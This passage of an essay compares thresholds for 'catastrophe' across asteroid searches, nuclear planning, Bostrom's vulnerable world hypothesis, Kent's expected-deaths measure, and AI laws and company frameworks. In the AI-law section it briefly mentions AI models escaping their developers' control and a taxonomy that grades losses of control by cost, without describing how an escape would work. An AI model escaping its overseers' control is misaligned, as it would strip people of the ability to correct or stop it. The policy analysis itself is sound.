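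The cutoff and the search goal came out of the same work. In 1992 a NASA workshop chaired by Morrison proposed a telescope survey for asteroids more than a kilometre across, a size towards the cautious end of the uncertain range. In 1998 NASA committed to finding 90 per cent of them within ten years, and it reached that goal a few years late.

In 2005 Congress told NASA to look for asteroids down to 140 metres, which could devastate a region but not the world. An advisory panel had compared the cost of further searching with the deaths it was expected to prevent. Once astronomers had found most of the large asteroids, smaller ones made up much of the remaining risk, and searching for them cost little compared with the damage they could do. The quarter-of-humanity cutoff had been a good way to decide what to look for first, but it did not justify ignoring smaller asteroids after that.

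No similar jump supports Bostrom's 15 per cent. The closest thing to one is the second-hand estimate of 40 per cent for the collapse of the world economy.

### Thresholds in AI law and company policy

AI laws and company policies set their thresholds in absolute amounts of harm, and those thresholds are much lower. California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), passed in 2025, defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that an advanced AI model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also involve the model doing one of a few listed things, such as helping somebody make a biological weapon, carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's control.

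New York's legislature passed a similar bill, the RAISE Act, in June 2025, with a threshold of 100 people killed or seriously injured, or $1 billion of damage. The governor's later amendments brought it closer to the Californian law. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* defines the "severe harm" it aims to prevent as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars of economic damage.

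Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, took their threshold for loss of control over AI systems from a 2011 US government assessment of threats to the country. The assessment counted a cyberattack on data as a national-level event if it cost $1 billion or more, which is about $1.4 billion after adjusting for inflation. Stix and colleagues call less costly events "deviations", costlier ones "bounded" losses of control, and human extinction a "strict" loss of control.

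| Cutoff | People | Money or output | What follows when harm reaches it |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | More than 50 killed or seriously injured | $1 billion | Developers must plan for the risk and publish the plan |
| RAISE Act, as first passed | 100 killed or seriously injured | $1 billion | Developers must write a safety plan |
| Stix and colleagues | None | $1.4 billion | The event counts as a loss of control |
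| OpenAI | Thousands killed or gravely injured | Hundreds of billions of dollars | Safeguards before release, or during development |
| Assured destruction | 20 to 25 per cent of Soviet citizens | Half of Soviet industry | The United States has enough warheads |
| Chapman and Morrison | A quarter of humanity | None | Astronomers search for asteroids of that size |
| Bostrom | 15 per cent of humanity | A fall of over half in world output for more than a decade | Mass surveillance or world government may be worth considering |

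Fifteen per cent of humanity is 25 million times SB 53's figure of 50 people. Halving world output for ten years would cost around $600 trillion, or 600,000 times SB 53's $1 billion.

Most of this gap makes sense given what each cutoff triggers. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, note that SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework and allows fines of up to $1 million each time a developer violates its own. These are small burdens for a company with billions in revenue, so a law can reasonably impose them to prevent fairly small disasters. Reaching OpenAI's cutoff can delay a product, which costs much more, so a higher cutoff is reasonable. Bostrom's remedies would change how everybody on Earth lives, so it makes sense that his cutoff is the highest.

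The explanation doesn't fit the asteroid search, which cost very little and had one of the highest cutoffs. Chapman and Morrison were identifying the point where the harm jumps, while the lawmakers were deciding when a duty should begin. The AI laws also aim to catch warning signs. Regulators would learn something about the next incident from one that kills 60 people, but a rule that covered only disasters killing a billion would apply too late.

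The two thresholds in SB 53's definition are closer to each other in severity than Bostrom's are. At the US Department of Transportation's $14.2 million per statistical life, 50 deaths are equivalent to $710 million, which is not far from the law's $1 billion damage threshold. The law also counts serious injuries towards the 50, however, which makes that threshold easier to meet. On the assumptions used earlier, Bostrom's output benchmark was only as bad as killing about 3.5 per cent of humanity, compared with the 15 per cent in his death benchmark.

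Measuring all harm in dollars creates a different problem. Stix and colleagues reviewed 130 works and found 12 scenarios concrete enough to price, with costs from $30 billion to about $550 trillion for human extinction. All 12 cost more than 20 times the paper's lower threshold, so that threshold doesn't distinguish between them. Halving world output for a decade would cost $600 trillion, slightly more than the figure for extinction, so extinction looks no worse than a very long depression. Stix and colleagues say that none of their boundaries is exact, and suggest that later work could use health or wellbeing instead of money.

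Company policies rarely state how likely a harm must be before they apply. Stelling and colleagues scored the safety frameworks of twelve AI developers, and all twelve scored below 25 per cent on defining the risk they would tolerate. The scores were low because the companies often used words like "severe" or "acceptable" without measurable conditions. OpenAI's "thousands" is more definite, but it covers any number from 2,000 upwards and does not specify a probability.

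### Bostrom's reason, tested

If "devastation" means harm bad enough to justify surveillance or world government, as Bostrom intends, the cutoff should depend on how bad the remedy is and how much it helps:

*smallest disaster worth preventing = cost of the remedy ÷ reduction in the probability of disaster*

Each cell of the table gives the share of humanity that the disaster would have to kill for the remedy to be worthwhile. The calculation uses the assumptions from the comparison of deaths and output: log utility, victims with 40 years left to live, and a year of life worth five years of consumption. It treats the cost of the remedy as a fall in everybody's income for a century, including what people would pay to avoid losing their privacy or their country's independence. It also assumes that the population stays constant and that harm in a hundred years counts as much as harm today.

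| Cost of the remedy | Removes a 10 per cent risk | Removes a 50 per cent risk | Removes a 95 per cent risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 per cent of income | 5 per cent | 1 per cent | 0.5 per cent |
| 10 per cent of income | 53 per cent | 11 per cent | 5.5 per cent |
| 25 per cent of income | Not worthwhile at any toll | 29 per cent | 15 per cent |

Bostrom estimated that his High-tech Panopticon would cost less than 1 per cent of world output. If money were the only cost, the system would be worth building to prevent a near-certain disaster that killed 0.5 per cent of humanity, about 44 million people, fewer than the Second World War killed. A cutoff of 15 per cent makes sense only if a century under such a system would be as bad for everyone as losing a quarter of their income. Constant surveillance could plausibly be that bad, and somebody who values privacy highly might think it worse, but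 Bostrom doesn't propose a figure.

The table also shows why the cutoff for deaths can't be chosen separately from the cutoff for probability. A remedy that costs 10 per cent of income is worthwhile against a 10 per cent risk of killing 53 per cent of humanity, but a 10 per cent risk isn't "extremely likely", so it would not make the vulnerable world hypothesis true. Drastic measures could therefore be justified even if the hypothesis is false. Bostrom can reply that he never offered the hypothesis as a complete test of policy.

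His two remedies also deserve different cutoffs. The remedy for Type-1 vulnerabilities is better policing, and for Type-2 vulnerabilities it is mostly better global governance. Someone who dreads surveillance but cares little about national sovereignty should set a lower death toll as the cutoff for world government than for surveillance. Narrower measures, such as background checks in biology laboratories, impose so little burden that preventing disasters far below the 15 per cent cutoff would justify them.

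Bostrom suggests that a state might build a surveillance system in advance and leave it mostly switched off, because a dangerous discovery could spread within hours or days. A system on standby intrudes much less than one in use, so the case for building it begins at a lower level of harm than the case for switching it on. But he accepts that the system would be "turnkey totalitarianism", ready for the wrong government to use. He hopes designers could reduce this danger by requiring several independent parties to approve each use. He also thinks a careful project begun in calm times might prevent a worse one in a crisis.

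That danger matters greatly to anyone who measures harm by the loss of long-run potential. Suppose surveillance would remove a 95 per cent chance of a disaster that killed 15 per cent of humanity, but would add a 5 per cent chance of a permanent dictatorship that destroyed nearly all of the future's value. The loss from the deaths would be a tiny fraction of that value, so surveillance would be worthwhile only if the disaster had more than about a 5.3 per cent chance of leaving humanity unable to recover, since 95 per cent of 5.3 per cent is 5 per cent. On this view the number of dead hardly matters, and the cutoff should be a probability that humanity never recovers.

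People have accepted more surveillance after far smaller disasters. The attacks of 11 September 2001 killed about 3,000 people, and Congress widened the government's surveillance powers within weeks. Bostrom calls even attacks of that size "insignificantly small-scale" by the standards of his paper. The new powers were much weaker than a camera around every neck, so the episode fits the idea that less harm is needed to justify milder remedies. It may also show that frightened people accept remedies without weighing them against the harm.

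### Arbitrary lines

Harm comes in degrees, so any cutoff will separate cases that are almost the same. A disaster that killed 14.9 per cent of humanity would be nearly as bad as one that killed 15.1 per cent. The exact number can be arbitrary even when there are good reasons to choose one within a certain range. For example, nobody becomes fit to vote overnight, and a voting age of 17 or 19 would have worked about as well as 18, but 5 or 50 would not.

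Bostrom's reasons for choosing 15 per cent support a rough size for the cutoff, but the exact figure is arbitrary. He wanted to cover only disasters clearly worse than the 1918 influenza, which a cutoff of 1 per cent would include. A cutoff of 90 per cent would exclude disasters that most people would accept a great deal of surveillance to prevent. He could have chosen 10, 20 or 25 per cent for the same reasons.

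Raising the cutoff from 10 to 15 per cent lowered the estimated probability of a worldwide catastrophe by only a fifth to a third. The choice can still determine whether a single event counts as a catastrophe, as it did for the simulated war that killed 14.6 per cent. There is little reason to treat that war as different in kind from one that killed 15 per cent, especially as uncertainty about soot affects the estimated death toll by far more than the gap between them.

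A fixed cutoff, unlike a vaguer one, also lets people hold each other to it. The physicist Adrian Kent gives an example of what happens without one. Before a particle collider opened at Brookhaven in the United States, two groups of physicists calculated upper limits on the chance that it would create strangelets and destroy the Earth. In *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, Kent (2003) reports that one group's first draft described a limit of about 1 in 10,000 as still leaving "a comfortable margin of error". The group removed the remark after he criticised it. Kent argues that people should agree on how much risk is acceptable before an experiment is proposed, because otherwise the physicists with a stake in it will judge whatever figure they obtain to be small enough.

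The same reasoning applies to companies. Stelling and colleagues argue that explicit tolerances make it easier to see when a company weakens its standards. They found that some companies had weakened their commitments without clear justification, and that several measure their risks relative to those of competitors, so everyone's standards could weaken together. A number set in advance, even somewhat arbitrarily, would be harder to change without anyone noticing.

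This defence is weaker for Bostrom's 15 per cent than for a safety limit, because nobody has to act when a technology crosses Bostrom's threshold. He stipulates the figure for a philosophical argument, and others are free to change it. It would need a much better justification if a government used it to decide when to install surveillance cameras.

### Graded levels and ranges

A scale with several levels, like those in *Climate Endgame* and *Planetary Solvency*, is an alternative to a single line. Near misses matter less on a scale, because an event just short of one level still counts at the level below. But a scale has more lines, each as arbitrary as the single one, and its levels can still be too wide. The middle category of the loss-of-control taxonomy runs from $1.4 billion to extinction, so it includes both a large cyberattack and the death of 15 per cent of humanity.

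Levels are most useful when each goes with a different response. For technology, one level of expected harm might justify licensing laboratories, a higher one monitoring all laboratory workers, and the highest monitoring the whole population.

Another option is to report results for many cutoffs at once. Engineers do this for industrial accidents by plotting how often an accident kills at least a given number of people. Regulators can then mark a limit on the same chart. For example, Britain's Health and Safety Executive considers the risk of an accident that kills 50 or more people intolerable if its estimated frequency is more than one in 5,000 a year. Like Bostrom's hypothesis, this rule combines a severity with a probability, but it uses a number for each.

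A chart like this could replace the yes-or-no question of whether a technology is a black ball with a quantity, the largest share of humanity that the technology is extremely likely to kill by default. On the earlier figures, "easy nukes" with 500 attackers would score about 6 per cent and "moderately easy bio-doom" about 24 per cent. A reader with a 5 per cent cutoff would call both black balls, while a reader with a 15 per cent cutoff would call only the second one a black ball. They could see that they disagreed only about the cutoff, not about the weapons. But "the world is vulnerable" would no longer be simply true or false, and that simplicity was part of the hypothesis's appeal.

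### Expected deaths

Kent proposes a measure that needs no cutoff for severity. Expected deaths are the probability of a disaster multiplied by the number of people it would kill:

*expected deaths = probability × number killed*

One group of physicists gave 2 in 100 million as an upper limit on the chance that the Brookhaven collider would destroy the Earth over ten years. With 6 billion people alive, that allows for up to 120 expected deaths. A second group's most cautious limit, 1 in 100,000, allows for up to 60,000.

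Kent defends counting expected deaths as real losses. He argues that a disaster that kills many people at once is at least as bad as the same number of separate deaths, and that people are generally averse to risk. A 2 in 100 million chance of killing 6 billion people is therefore at least as bad as killing 120 people for certain. He is sure that nobody would have approved a collider that was certain to kill 120 people, and guesses that most people would accept fewer than about ten such deaths. A physicist who led the safety study at CERN called it "absurd" to multiply the probability by the world's population, which Kent considers a sign that physicists are not experts in risk.

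He then compares the collider with British rules on radioactive waste, which require operators to keep reducing the risk until the chance of serious harm falls below one in a million a year. An accident of that kind would typically kill about five people. Scaling from five deaths to 6 billion limits the acceptable chance of destroying the Earth to about 1 in 10^15 a year. Counting future generations, he estimates the loss at 10^17 lives, which lowers the limit to about 1 in 10^22 a year.

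These limits are very strict, and Kent answers several objections to them:

- They ignore the benefits of the experiment. He accepts that this is partly fair, but says that benefits could only make a risk worth taking, and could not make it negligible.
- They would stop all progress. He doubts this, since more research beforehand could have reduced the collider's limit considerably, and he would reconsider if somebody showed that the policy couldn't be applied consistently.
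- People care about more than survival. He agrees, but thinks that lives are the value on which most people agree.

Another objection to Kent's limit of 1 in 10^15 is that new risks are acceptable if they are smaller than natural ones. An asteroid 10 kilometres across hits the Earth about once in 100 million years, so this standard would allow a risk around 10 million times larger than Kent's limit.

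Using expected deaths therefore still requires an arbitrary choice about how many are acceptable, and the answers here range over fourteen powers of ten. Any error in the probability also makes the expected deaths wrong. Kent notes that the physicists had calculated upper limits and that the true risk may well have been zero, so the figure of 120 was not a forecast. Arthur Compton, a leader of the wartime atomic bomb project, reportedly said that he would have stopped the first test if the chance of destroying the world had been more than 3 in a million. With about 2.3 billion people alive, that limit amounts to around 7,000 expected deaths. Hans Bethe, who had worked on the bomb, suspected that Compton had made the number up.

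Counting expected deaths makes catastrophes comparable with everyday causes of death. The superforecasters in the 2022 tournament gave a 9 per cent chance that some catastrophe would kill more than a tenth of humanity by 2100. With today's population, that is at least 75 million expected deaths, or nearly a million a year, close to the number of people who die on the world's roads. But the comparison leaves out the reason for Bostrom's cutoff. Road deaths happen separately while society keeps functioning, whereas the deaths in a catastrophe might happen together and cause the collapse of the farms, hospitals and governments that survivors depend on. Kent's claim that many deaths at once are at least as bad as the same number of separate ones allows for this, but doesn't quantify how much worse they are.
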